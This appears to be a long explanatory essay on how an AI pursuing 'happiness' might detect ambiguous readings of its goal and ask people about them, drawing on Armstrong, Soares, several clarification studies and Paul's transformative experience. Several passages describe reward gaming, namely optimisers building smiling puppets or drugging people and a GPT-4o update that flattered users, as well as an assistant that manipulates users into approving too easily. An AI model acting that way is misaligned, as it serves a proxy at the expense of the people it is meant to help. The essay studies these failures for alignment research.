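# Asking people what their happiness means in unprecedented situations

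## Why an AI would have to ask what happiness means

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and "make people happy" is one of its standard examples of an instruction that is hard to convey. An AI given that instruction has to learn what "happy" means from examples in ordinary human lives. In those lives, good moods, smiles, satisfied answers to surveys, pleasant memories and completed projects mostly occur together, so the examples leave open which of them the word refers to. This ambiguity does little harm as long as the AI acts in ordinary ways, but it matters when the AI can bring about lives of a kind nobody has led, in which people have some of these things without the others. Since 2015, a number of researchers have suggested that an AI in this position should stop and ask people what they meant.

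### A label for features that go together

Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used happiness as the main example in his 2021 essay *Reward splintering for AI design*. He treats the word as a label for a collection of correlated features, including a feeling of well-being or joy, a genuine smile, the answer "I am happy" in a survey, and brain chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine. People take other features in the collection for granted, namely that a happy being is biological, with experiences and an identity that continue over time. Armstrong compares happiness with the "g factor" in intelligence research, which psychologists explicitly define as a correlation between abilities at different mental tasks.

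The features that usually accompany happiness, such as smiling and saying that one is happy, don't always occur together. People with frozen facial muscles cannot smile but can certainly be happy, so it takes little argument to drop smiling from the concept. Anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories, is a harder case. Armstrong calls it a judgement call whether someone with the condition is truly happy, and his own instinct is to widen the word to include them. A simple program that prints "I am happy" forever has only the report of happiness. He would give it a separate term, "simple algorithmic happiness", and exclude it from the main concept.

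Splintering happens when features that always went together when someone learned a concept no longer do so in new situations. A reading is one way of extending "happiness" to the new cases that still fits all the old ones. Some old concepts have a single obvious extension and others have several. Armstrong gave the example of temperature in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP. Remarks like "it feels hot today" led both to the physicist's quantity and to the study of how heat feels to a person. People could keep both because they use the word to describe things, and a description can divide the world in whatever way suits its purpose. Armstrong notes that nationality is a key concept for a historian and a poor one for a geneticist, while eye colour is the reverse.

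An AI's goal leaves less freedom to define happiness than psychology does. If psychologists decided that people with anterograde amnesia lack "true happiness", they would be redrawing a category, perhaps usefully. If an AI's goal used the same definition, those people's contentment would not count, and the AI would be free to sacrifice it for anything that did. A definition can also be too wide. If the printing program qualifies as happy, the easiest way to increase happiness is to run more copies of it.

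*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) works through a case of the second kind. In 2001, Bill Hibbard suggested that engineers train a system to recognise positive emotion in faces, voices and body language, and then build a more powerful system to bring about as much of that emotion as possible. Soares expects the powerful system to manufacture huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures that set off the recogniser. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

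To explain the result, Soares describes three ways outcomes could vary: how many human-shaped objects appear happy, how large they are, and how much they matter morally. Nearly all human experience falls in a small part of this range, where such objects are about two metres tall and are people. Hibbard's goal depends only on the number, so a system pursuing it would change size and moral worth in whatever way raises the number. Soares cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that an optimiser will often push any variable missing from its objective to an extreme value. Patching the goal helps little. If the programmers require real humans, the system may drug those humans, and if the programmers forbid drugs, it may stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly.

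In Armstrong's worked example, an AI with no special powers deals with people one after another, and each person then clicks either "I'm happy with that interaction" or "I'm disappointed with that interaction". During training, the click determines the reward. The AI later begins to track whether people arrive in a good mood, which improves its predictions and raises no doubt about its goal. It then begins to track smiles, and finds that they coincide almost perfectly with happy clicks in the training data. Its goal could now be either smiles or happy clicks, but the difference doesn't yet matter because whatever produces one produces the other. It starts to matter when the AI meets smiling people who leave before the survey and bored people who click at random, because both goals fit all the training data but now call for different behavior.

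Something close to this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model aimed to please users, partly by validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. Futurism quoted the company's explanation that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that its changes had weakened the main signal that held such behaviour in check. The clicks no longer matched what was good for users. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it, and didn't need to ask anyone what happiness means. This case was easier than the ones that worry Armstrong because people have long known about flattery and have a word for it.

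The problem is harder when the AI's own actions separate the features. Armstrong imagines an AI that enforces the law. The law is fixed throughout its training, but a powerful AI could influence what the law is, and "the law is enforced" could then come true in ways nobody had in mind. He wants an AI to treat such separations with extra caution. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) makes a similar point about consent. An assistant learns to get users' explicit approval before it does anything consequential. Over time it wins their trust, since trusting users are easier to assist, and they begin to approve things they would once have refused. Approval and free choice coincided in the training examples, but the assistant's own success has separated them.

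### The proposal to ask

Soares suggests in his paper that a learner should ask people about such gaps. He imagines a training set in which programmers rate real happy people highly and real suffering low. The simplest rule that fits these ratings is that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable. The programmers could easily have left out a smiling puppet with a low rating because the point seemed too obvious to need an example. Soares concludes that a safe learner must identify for itself new dimensions that might matter but on which it has no training data, then ask its operators about them. He offers no method for doing this, and warns that such a system might spend weeks asking trivial questions before it reached an important one.

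Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, made this a separate research topic, which they called "inductive ambiguity identification". They retell a parable about a neural network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy day, and the network had learned to measure brightness. Taylor and colleagues want a system that would notice it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and ask the user about it, without asking unnecessary questions.

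The closest known technique is active learning, in which a program keeps every hypothesis that fits its data and requests labels that would rule some of them out. Most versions assume either a very simple set of hypotheses or a future that resembles the training data. The second assumption fails for an AI that changes people's lives, because its own actions make the future differ from the training data.

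In both of these accounts somebody already knows the answer. The programmers would say at once that a puppet's smile does not count, and the army knows whose tank is whose. Armstrong, who introduced the term "model splintering" in 2020 and applied it to rewards from the start, also considered cases where the human concept has a gap too. People learned "happiness" from the same ordinary lives as the AI did, so they may have no answer ready to a question about amnesia. In the AXRP interview he denied that there is a true essence of human value for an AI to find. In his view, people have pieces of values, formed across the situations they have met or imagined, and these often contradict one another when someone tries to make them precise. He still thought some ways of extending these values were better than others. His favourite example is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes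 for women, which he considers fairly direct even though the people who wrote the phrase did not intend it.

Armstrong proposes three responses for an AI whose goal has splintered. It can act conservatively, choosing plans that do tolerably well under every reading of the goal over plans that do very well under one and badly under another. It can ask for advice, ideally with the question that best separates readings that fit the old data well but that no single plan can satisfy together. Or it can extend the concept of happiness using people's own standards for how to extend it. Armstrong calls these standards meta-preferences, and they include consistency, simplicity, respect for the individual and analogy with other values. Sometimes the AI only needs to consider why people care about happiness. They value it as an inner state, so if smiles stop matching feelings, the AI should follow the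 feelings. If these standards allow several extensions, Armstrong would accept a conservative mixture of them. He expects advice to stop being useful once an AI can predict, and thereby choose, the replies it will get.

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer on the idea with Armstrong among its authors, uses death as its example. Before the twentieth century, they write, people defined death as the stopping of the heart, and a police AI that had learned this definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons. Medicine has since moved to brain death, and a technology for rebuilding brains would force another revision. They use "concept extrapolation" to mean extending a concept into new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible, and "value extrapolation" when the concept is a goal. Death is an easier case than happiness, though. A stopped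 heart mattered because the patient would never wake up, so when it no longer meant that, nobody had much doubt about which one should define death. It is far less clear that contentment and memory are related this way, with one merely a sign of the other.

Other research also starts from the idea that values depend on concepts. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023) studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. They showed that a machine that ignores a person's concepts can be systematically wrong about that person's values, and they proposed that it infer both together. Their experiments suggest that people do this when they interpret the behaviour of others. If so, an AI has to know what concepts a person uses before it can make much sense of their answer to a question about happiness.

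Soares recognized that an AI with a good enough model of human beings might work out, without asking, that people care more about whether smiling figures have brains than about the breeze around them. A system that had read most of what people have written about happiness could presumably settle many such points. But this kind of inference depends on people having an answer and leaving evidence of it, and there is little evidence about choices nobody has ever faced.

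Spizzirri argues against asking because deferring to human judgement on every decision does not scale, and because a person's answer shows only what someone chose, not what anyone ought to choose. The first objection is a good reason to ask rarely. The second applies equally to learning from behaviour, ratings or written principles, so it gives an AI no reason to prefer those methods to asking.

### The memory-pruning example

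In this hypothetical case, an AI tasked with promoting people's happiness finds a way to fade their memories of repeated pleasures, so that a favourite song or a familiar view feels new each time. "Happiness" could mean feeling content (reading F) or having a life that one remembers and endorses (reading L), and both readings fit everything the AI has learned. In the lives it learned from, people who felt content also tended to look back on their lives with approval, so it never had to tell F from L.

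| Plan | Score under F | Score under L |
|---|---|---|
| Prune memories | 10 | 0 |
| Leave memories alone | 6 | 6 |

Pruning memories scores best under F, at 10, because every pleasure feels new. It scores 0 under L because it removes what the person would look back on. The AI gives each reading a probability of 0.5, so pruning has an expected score of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Leaving memories alone scores 6 under either reading, so without further information the AI would leave them alone. That choice would lose 4 points if people meant F, whereas pruning would lose 6 if they meant L.

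These sums put F and L on the same scale, which is a large simplification. Spizzirri, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, holds that some human values have no common measure. For anyone who agrees with him, the scores only illustrate the conflict.

The two readings resemble a distinction in the psychology of well-being. Kahneman and Riis separate an experiencing self, which lives through each moment, from a self that remembers and evaluates. They suggest that a moment lasts up to three seconds, so a waking day contains about 20,000, almost all of which are forgotten. When someone asks how good a holiday was, the remembering self answers. More such surveys would therefore do little to help the AI choose between F and L, since each answer is a memory of a feeling and fits either reading. Armstrong's instinct about amnesia does not settle the choice either, because one can count the contentment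 of people who cannot form memories and still refuse to take memories away from people who have them.

The AI lacks the answer to a clarifying question, which is a question it asks a person in order to choose between readings. To get a usable answer, it has to notice that F and L have diverged and judge whether the difference is worth asking about. It must then find out whether people have any answer to give about a life with faded memories, which none of them has lived, and word the question without suggesting an answer. It has to choose its respondents, the people or groups it asks, and ask them no more questions than they can manage. It must also avoid steering them towards the reading that is easier to satisfy. Then it has to act on the replies, even if the respondents split evenly between F and L.

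## Deciding when to ask and which question comes first

An AI can't ask which reading of its goal people intend until it notices that there is more than one, and it has no sign of this as long as the readings lead to the same plan. Noticing a second reading isn't enough reason to ask, because almost any word has readings that differ somewhere and every question takes up someone's time. The AI has to work out which differences affect what it is about to do.

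### Noticing that readings have come apart

In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong describes a test for how far a goal has splintered. The AI starts with situations that people have labelled with rewards. It keeps several possible reward functions, which are rules that give a score to any situation, and gives more weight to those that match the labels closely and are simple to state. The AI then compares how well it could do on average if it pursued each function alone with how well it could do with a single plan judged by a weighted mixture of them all. The worse the single plan does by comparison, the more the goal has splintered.

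In symbols, let R₁ to Rₙ be the reward functions, w₁ to wₙ their weights, and V(R) the highest expected score that any plan can reach under R. Then:

gap = w₁V(R₁) + … + wₙV(Rₙ) − V(w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ)

The gap cannot be negative, because no compromise plan can score higher on a function than the plan optimized for that function. It is zero if one plan is best under every function, and it grows as the best plans for different functions become less compatible. Armstrong has the AI conclude that its goal has splintered once the gap passes a threshold, but he doesn't say what the threshold should be.

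In the memory-pruning example, the best score is 10 under F and 6 under L, which averages to 8 with weights of 0.5. The best single plan, leaving memories alone, scores 6 on the mixture, so the gap is 2. Before the AI discovered how to fade memories, leaving them alone was its only plan and the gap was zero. F and L were just as different then, but the AI had no way to act on the difference. By this measure, a goal can splinter just because the AI gains a new ability.

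The result depends on scores that can't be determined from the old labels. Suppose the AI scored a life with pruned memories at 3 under L instead of 0. Pruning would then average 6.5, the gap would shrink to 1.5, and the AI would prune unless someone told it not to. Both versions of L give every ordinary life the same score, so the training data can't be used to choose between them.

The test also covers only the readings the AI has listed. An AI that listed F but not L would find a gap of zero and start pruning. A common way to detect doubt is to train several reward models on the same data and ask a person when the models disagree, but this fails if they have all learned the same easy rule.

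An AI can sometimes settle a case its training didn't cover by learning more. Armstrong imagines an AI that is both a police officer and a social worker, with one reward for enforcing the law and another for making people happy. If these goals never conflicted in training but later do, the AI may realise that its programmers approved of both, and treat their approval as the more general goal. It would then have one less question to ask, although approval can also differ from what people want, as it did with the assistant whose users learned to approve too easily.

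In 2022, Aligned AI, a company Armstrong co-founded, turned the problem of finding the missing reading into an exercise for image classifiers. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* introduces HappyFaces, a set of pictures of faces with a word written across each one. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and unsmiling faces the word "SAD", so the labels could refer to either the expression or the text. A second set has no labels and includes smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling faces marked "HAPPY". A program has to learn two classifiers from these sets, one for expressions and one for text. It can then show a person an unsmiling face marked "HAPPY" and ask how to classify it. If the person answers "sad", the labels were about expressions.

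That answer is more useful than an ordinary label because the program learns from it not only what to call the strange picture, but also which of its two classifiers to use on every other picture.

The exercise rewards programs that can separate the two features after seeing few conflicting pictures. When such pictures made up 10% of the unlabelled set, the best method scored 0.925. A program that had learned only the text would score 0.75, because it would get the text right every time and the expression right half the time, so 0.925 is less impressive than it looks. Aligned AI eventually wants a method that can detect the split from a single picture, or from one that the program has only predicted. An AI considering memory pruning would need to detect the split from a prediction, so that it notices the problem before it has faded anybody's memories.

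HappyFaces simplifies the task by fixing the number of features at two. One commenter on the post suggested that an AI might need more than two classifiers to be ready for every possible split. The company replied that it meant the exercise as a toy model of a tool for engineers, who would know their field and use the tool to catch splits in systems they already monitored.

Armstrong and his colleagues also tried the approach on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the far right of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same rewards. When the coin is somewhere else, ordinary agents run to the right and pick it up only by accident. The new agent explored these levels without receiving rewards and worked out both possible goals. It then showed a person two images, each of which would earn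 a high reward under one of the goals, and asked which was right.

One answer was enough to settle the goal. The researchers compared their agents with a baseline that moved and jumped to the right at random. A standard trained agent beat the baseline by a small margin. The agent that asked beat it by more than four times the standard agent's margin, and a cautious version that asked nothing and went for both goals beat it by twice the standard agent's margin. Caution was a decent substitute for asking in CoinRun because an agent can reach the coin and the right-hand wall in the same game, but an AI can't both fade a memory and keep it.

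### What a question is worth

The value of information is how much better the AI can expect its decision to turn out if it gets an answer first. Decision theorists developed the idea in the 1960s. To calculate it, the AI works out the best plan for each possible answer, averages the expected results weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the result it would expect from acting without asking.

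In the memory-pruning example, acting at once means leaving memories alone, for a score of 6. Suppose the AI can instead ask people which reading they meant and get a perfectly reliable answer. Half the time they say F, and the AI prunes and scores 10. The other half they say L, and it leaves memories alone and scores 6. The average is 8, so the question is worth 2. This equals Armstrong's gap, as it always does when his weights are probabilities. The AI can therefore use a single calculation to detect that its goal has splintered and to find how much a perfect answer would help.

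Asking helps only if people answer F, because if they answer L, the AI does what it would have done anyway. In effect, the AI is asking for permission to prune. If people wrongly refuse, they are no worse off than if it had never asked, but if they wrongly agree, they lose 6.

Answers about lives that nobody has lived may well be unreliable, so suppose an answer is right with probability q, whichever reading people really meant. After hearing "F", the AI expects pruning to score 10q, which beats 6 only if q is above 0.6. For any q of at least 0.6, the expected score after asking is 0.5 × 10q + 0.5 × 6, or 5q + 3. Subtracting the 6 that it could have had without asking gives the value of the question:

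value = 5q − 3

A perfect answer is worth 2, as before. An answer that is right 70% of the time is worth only 0.5, and one that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because no answer would give the AI a reason to prune. The AI should ask only if the answer is worth more than the burden of asking. If the burden of interrupting someone is 0.5 on this scale, the answer has to be right more than 70% of the time.

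Many systems instead ask whichever question would reduce their uncertainty most. Uncertainty can be measured in bits, and two equally likely possibilities make one bit. Suppose the AI also doesn't know whether "content" means calm or joyful, considers the two equally likely, and its plans score the same either way. A reliable answer would remove one bit of uncertainty but wouldn't affect which plan the AI chooses. A system that tried to reduce uncertainty would still ask this question before asking about F and L, because answers about F and L that are right 70% of the time would remove only about 0.12 bits, even though asking for them is worth 0.5.

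The two approaches can disagree even about a single question. The table shows how the value of a perfectly reliable answer about F and L depends on how likely the AI thought F was beforehand.

| Probability of F before asking | Uncertainty | Value of a reliable answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.97 bits | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.6 |

Uncertainty is greatest at 0.5, but the answer is most useful at 0.6, where the two plans have the same expected score and the AI has the least reason to prefer either.

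### Assistants that compare asking with acting

Researchers have begun to build this reasoning into assistants based on language models. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method called REVOIR. When a user makes an ambiguous request, a language model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. It then drafts possible questions. For each question, the assistant simulates the reply that a user with each of those intentions would give, updates its scores, and estimates how well it could then do the task. It asks its best question only if the expected result, after subtracting a penalty for the effort of reading and answering, is better than the expected result of acting now.

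Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" to mean the expected result after an answer, which in the memory-pruning example would be 8 rather than 2. They compare it with the 6 expected from acting at once, so the decision is the same. They also prove that asking can't lower the expected result, before subtracting the burden of asking, if the assistant always chooses the best action, because it can ignore the answer. But the proof assumes that a question changes only what the assistant knows, so it doesn't cover questions that change what people want.

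REVOIR also accounts for what it could learn by acting first and letting the user correct it. If corrections take little effort, acting first can be better than asking. In the tests where users could make corrections, REVOIR was the only method to cut its total number of questions and corrections. The same reasoning would be risky for memory pruning, because people whose memories had faded might no longer know what they had lost and would have little reason to complain.

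The researchers tested REVOIR on two tasks. One used 2,000 ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has been filmed several times. With a small language model, REVOIR's best score for correctness was 0.553 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. A version that tried only to reduce uncertainty asked up to nine questions and never reached 0.54. These differences are small, but there was little room for improvement. An assistant that answered immediately scored 0.495, and one that had seen the right answer scored 0.619. A simpler method that took a majority vote among 20 attempts did slightly better than REVOIR, at 0.564, but processed more than three times as much text.

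REVOIR's advantage was much clearer on the other task, in which an assistant prepares breakfast in a simulated kitchen for an invented user with hidden preferences, such as wanting drinks served first. The table gives the results for users whose preferences the assistants had not seen.

| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
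| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows all preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the fine-tuned assistant, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. For users whose preferences were among its examples, the figures were 58.8% and 44.1%. These results come from a version of REVOIR that had read the preference lists of other invented users. Without those lists, it did about as well as the assistant that always asked, while asking two questions instead of 22.

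The assistant's performance depended heavily on how it represented its uncertainty. The best versions kept a separate probability for each preference, so they could ask about one at a time. Versions that guessed at complete lists of preferences, with no examples to learn from, satisfied only 33–36%, no better than ReAct, a standard method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. A question is only as useful as the list of things the user might mean, and Armstrong's test has the same weakness.

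Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning agents do not make up for this by thinking harder. ReAct agents asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort rose, and very few above the "low" setting. The researchers suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to write a better answer, not to check whether they had understood the question. They saw similar trends in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but tested only the companies' smaller models, so larger ones may behave differently.

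One of the models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, often avoided the problem by answering every version of a question at once. When asked about Santa, it listed the actors from four productions. This strategy scored well because the graders didn't penalise long answers. Listing every answer is sensible for an ambiguous question about films, but an AI that has to decide what to do with someone's memories can't act on every interpretation.

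In these tests of REVOIR, another language model rather than a person played the user, with instructions that included "You know what you meant". The simulated user could answer a question from the intention it had been given or dismiss the question as irrelevant, but it could not discover that it had never decided what it meant. REVOIR still did well when simulated users were inattentive and brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies like "Just go with your best guess". Nine people reviewed some of the conversations, and their judgements of whether the final answer was satisfactory matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. This is some evidence that the simulation resembles people who know what they want.

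REVOIR requires no training, whereas Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a model to ask, using separate rewards for when it asked and how. Their method, CIGAsk, gives the model a bonus for asking about an ambiguous request and a penalty for answering one straight away. It also penalises questions about clear requests, but gives no bonus for answering those without asking. It scores a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model produces the correct answer.

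On a set of questions about financial tables, a ReAct agent without this training asked about 33% of the ambiguous requests and 41% of the clear ones, so it was more likely to ask when it didn't need to. After training with CIGAsk, a model of the same size asked about 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones, and its answers were much closer to the correct ones. Li and colleagues found that removing the reward for when to ask made the model miss many more ambiguous requests. But the two rewards require someone to mark each request as clear or ambiguous and supply the correct answer in advance, which nobody can yet do for a choice between F and L.

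Robots that learn from demonstrations have a related problem. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone teaching a robot to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The person always keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it. The researchers have the robot look for features that vary more than they would if the person were paying attention to them. It then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations.

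They tested the question itself with 12 people and a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved what it learned by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it only asked for more demonstrations, or first showed people what it had learned so far, what it learned got slightly worse. The improvement was small. The feature the robot named was also always the right one, so the study didn't test whether it could work out which feature to ask about. The researchers tested that separately in simulation, where their method generally learned faster than asking about features at random.

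The robot's way of finding gaps would probably miss the one between contentment (F) and approval of one's life (L). The robot looks for something that varied too much, but these two are hard to tell apart because they varied together. In a set of good, ordinary lives, both would be consistently high, so the robot would treat both as well understood.

REVOIR, CIGAsk and the robot study all assume that the user already has an intention. The user knows which film they meant or which year's accounts they wanted, and before the robot study began, Merker and colleagues told participants to keep the arm away from the laptop. The results are good evidence that an AI can learn to recover an intention with few questions, but they don't show that it would get anything useful from someone who has never had to choose between contentment and memory.

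### Choosing the first question

The order of questions matters for Soares's learner, which looks for dimensions missing from its training data and asks about them. The data may not settle whether happiness counts for less on a windy day, whether it counts for less at high elevation, or whether a smiling figure needs a brain to count as happy. A learner that looks only for gaps has no reason to ask about brains first, so it might ask about wind and elevation before it gets to them.

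The AI can order its questions by the value of information. It would almost certainly carry on with the same plan whatever people said about the wind, but their answer about brains could determine whether it looks after people or manufactures puppets, so the question about brains comes first. Armstrong's advice to ask about readings that no single plan can satisfy leads to the same order, because a question has no value if one plan is best whatever the answer.

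How much a topic matters depends on what the AI plans to do, though. Elevation hardly matters while people stay where they live, but it would be worth asking about if the AI's best plan were to move everyone up a mountain. The AI can start by asking about whatever its preferred plan would change most, compared with the lives it learned from. Memory pruning, for example, removes memories that people in those lives could count on keeping, so the AI should ask about that loss first.

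Some questions also depend on the answers to others. The AI needs to know whether contentment means calm or joy only if people meant F. If a figure must have a brain to count as happy, the size of a brainless figure doesn't matter. Asking the more general question first can make the others unnecessary. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* uses one picture to choose between two whole classifiers with the same aim.

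Judging questions one at a time can also make an AI stop asking too early. An answer about F and L that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing by itself. But an AI could ask two people whose answers are each right 60% of the time and whose mistakes are independent. If both say F, the probability of F rises to about 0.69, so pruning has an expected score of about 6.9, which is better than leaving memories alone. Both say F 26% of the time, so the pair of questions is worth 0.24. An AI that looked only one question ahead would never ask the first person. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that REVOIR has this limitation, which they accepted because looking further ahead takes much more computation.

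### Whether language models already know the answer

Soares allowed that an AI might settle the question about brains without asking. Language models have since read much of what people have written about happiness, so one objection is that they already know what people mean by it and don't need to ask.

Recent work with robots supports part of this objection. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that has seen someone pack a paintbrush for an art class and later finds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. A robot might pack the scrubber if it went by appearance, or the toothbrush if it went by name. GIFT has a language model infer that the person wanted art supplies, so the robot packs the clay. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, this worked better than relying on appearance or name, and the robot never had to ask a question.

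Merker and colleagues similarly use a language model to shorten the robot's list of questions. They added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker to their simulated table, and the model left these objects off the list because a typical person wouldn't care how close the coffee came to them. It would presumably leave out Soares's questions about wind and elevation too. The objection is right in cases like these, where nearly everyone would immediately give the same answer, and an AI that asked anyway would be wasting people's time.

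General knowledge helps less when the answer depends on what a particular person wanted. Amin and colleagues point out that the paintbrush also fits the intention to set aside painting supplies, in which case the robot should leave the clay behind. A model can estimate which intention is more likely, but only the person knows. Similarly, in HappyFaces, someone who wanted to read the text and someone who wanted to detect emotions could have produced exactly the same labelled pictures. Even a model with complete information about smiles would need the person to say which they wanted.

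There may be no answer for F and L, because almost everyone who has written about happiness was thinking of people who kept their memories. A model can still draw on what it has learned from these writers to give each reading a starting probability, which it needs to work out whether to ask.

The model could be too sure of that probability. Suppose it puts the probability of F at 0.9 because people so often describe happiness as a feeling. Pruning would then have an expected score of 9, and a reliable answer would raise that by only 0.6. If asking lowered the score by more than 0.6, the model would prune without asking, and people would lose 6 if they had meant L. The model's confidence would come entirely from ordinary lives, where F and L agree.

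## Whether people have an answer about lives nobody has lived

A person asked about F and L may have no answer ready but will probably give one anyway, since people usually answer questions. The AI then has to work out whether the answer expresses a view the person holds.

### Unstated and underdefined preferences

Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't stated in enough detail from preferences that are underdefined, meaning that nothing about the person settles the new case. Suppose someone tells a robot to put one toy brick on top of another, and the robot flips the brick over instead. The person never mentioned flipping but would say at once that it doesn't count. Asking more questions can reveal this kind of unstated preference. Armstrong argues that more feedback won't be enough if the preference is underdefined, and that the AI then needs another way to resolve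 the ambiguity.

Armstrong gives honour as an example of a concept that has already splintered. It has covered reputation, chastity, vengeance and personal integrity, yet people in societies that prized honour mostly felt it was one definite thing. He imagines Homer programming an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. If that AI had asked whether someone with great integrity and no reputation had honour, many Greeks would presumably have answered confidently. A confident reply is therefore weak evidence that the person had an answer before hearing the question.

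Armstrong expects the concept of happiness to splinter too. He thinks there is no answer to whether someone without continuity of experience could be happy, and that people will have to choose which features to attach to the word. He still considers some choices plainly wrong, such as counting statues of happy people as happy. On this view, his instinct that people with anterograde amnesia can be happy is a suggestion for extending the word, not evidence of what it already meant.

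A respondent could lack an answer about memory pruning for three reasons. She may not know what the life would feel like, for example whether hearing a song "for the first time" every week would be delightful or slightly disorienting. Information can help with this. She may know how it would feel but not how she would value it, because she has never had to weigh fresh pleasures against a past she can look back on. Reflection can help with that. Or there may be no fact about how she values it, in which case neither information nor reflection would uncover an answer.

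Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, note that standard decision theory assumes a person always either prefers one of two outcomes or is indifferent between them. Philosophers test for missing preferences by making one option slightly better. If a respondent can't choose between pruning and keeping her memories, the AI could add an extra day's holiday to the offer of pruning. If she had been exactly indifferent, she would now choose pruning. If she still can't choose, she has no preference between the two.

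Such a gap also undermines the calculations about when to ask. The AI gave F and L a probability of 0.5 each, which assumes that people meant one of them. If they meant neither, there is no fact for those probabilities to describe, and it makes no sense to say that an answer is right 70% of the time.

### Choosing an experience one has never had

The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that people can't rationally make some of their most important choices by imagining how things will turn out. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) describes Dracula offering someone a single chance to become a vampire. Dracula's minions are enthusiastic about their lives, and a friend who has become a vampire says you have to become one to understand the value of being one. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally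 transformative if it changes the person's core preferences or sense of who they are. A transformative experience is both. Her real-life examples include emigrating, joining the military and having a child.

She made the argument about parenthood in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015). Dougherty and colleagues set it out in four premises:

1. Some life decisions may lead to an experience that is epistemically transformative for the person deciding.
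2. If an experience is epistemically transformative for someone, she doesn't know beforehand what it would be like.
3. If she doesn't know what an experience would be like, she can't rationally judge the value for her of an outcome that consists of having it.
4. If she can't rationally judge that value, she can't rationally choose between options when one of them leads to that outcome.

It follows that she can't make such decisions rationally. Memory pruning fits the first two premises even better than parenthood does, because a prospective parent can at least talk to people who have children.

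Dougherty and colleagues reject the third premise. They argue that people can judge the value of an experience without knowing what it is like, as almost everyone does with torture. They imagine a fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet, which offers an experience hardly anyone has had elsewhere. Thousands of customers have tried it, and all greatly valued it. A newcomer has no idea what the experience is like but has excellent reason to go in.

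People can also learn from behaviour. Anyone who sees a dog running along a beach can tell that it is enjoying itself, without knowing what that is like for the dog. Similar experiences help too, so someone who has hated every intensely salty and savoury food will probably hate Vegemite. Dougherty and colleagues add that Paul's argument would rule out far too much. Accepting a first date has some chance of leading to parenthood, so decision theory would not apply even to that decision.

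According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul answers the point about testimony by arguing that someone who relies on other people's ratings isn't choosing on the basis of what the experience would be like. Paul thinks an authentic choice requires the person choosing to assign the value herself. Dougherty and colleagues reply that other people's reports can be good evidence about whether she will satisfy her own preferences, so her choice can be authentic even if the evidence is second-hand. Their reply is convincing for the Mystery Closet, where everyone agrees. They accept that the decision is harder when reports are scarce or conflict, but attribute this to poor evidence, which is a familiar problem.

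If nobody has lived a life, there are no reports of it and no behaviour to observe. That leaves only the argument from similar experiences, which is weaker. Many people have enjoyed rereading a novel after forgetting the plot, but they still remembered the rest of their lives. Their enjoyment is therefore limited evidence about a life in which someone forgot every pleasure before repeating it.

Statistics are hard to apply even when many people have had the experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates an argument by the philosopher Sarah Moss with invented figures for childbirth. Half of the people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who might decline one can't assume her own chance is 50%. An AI that used figures from the lives most similar to a pruned life would face the same difficulty, because it couldn't tell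 whether the remaining differences mattered as much as the epidural does.

Another reply is that people can choose on grounds other than how a life would feel. Sharadin (2015) argues that Paul's conclusion doesn't follow even if a future parent can't know what parenthood is like. She can still know that parenthood usually means less sleep and less money, and she may have plenty of experience of both.

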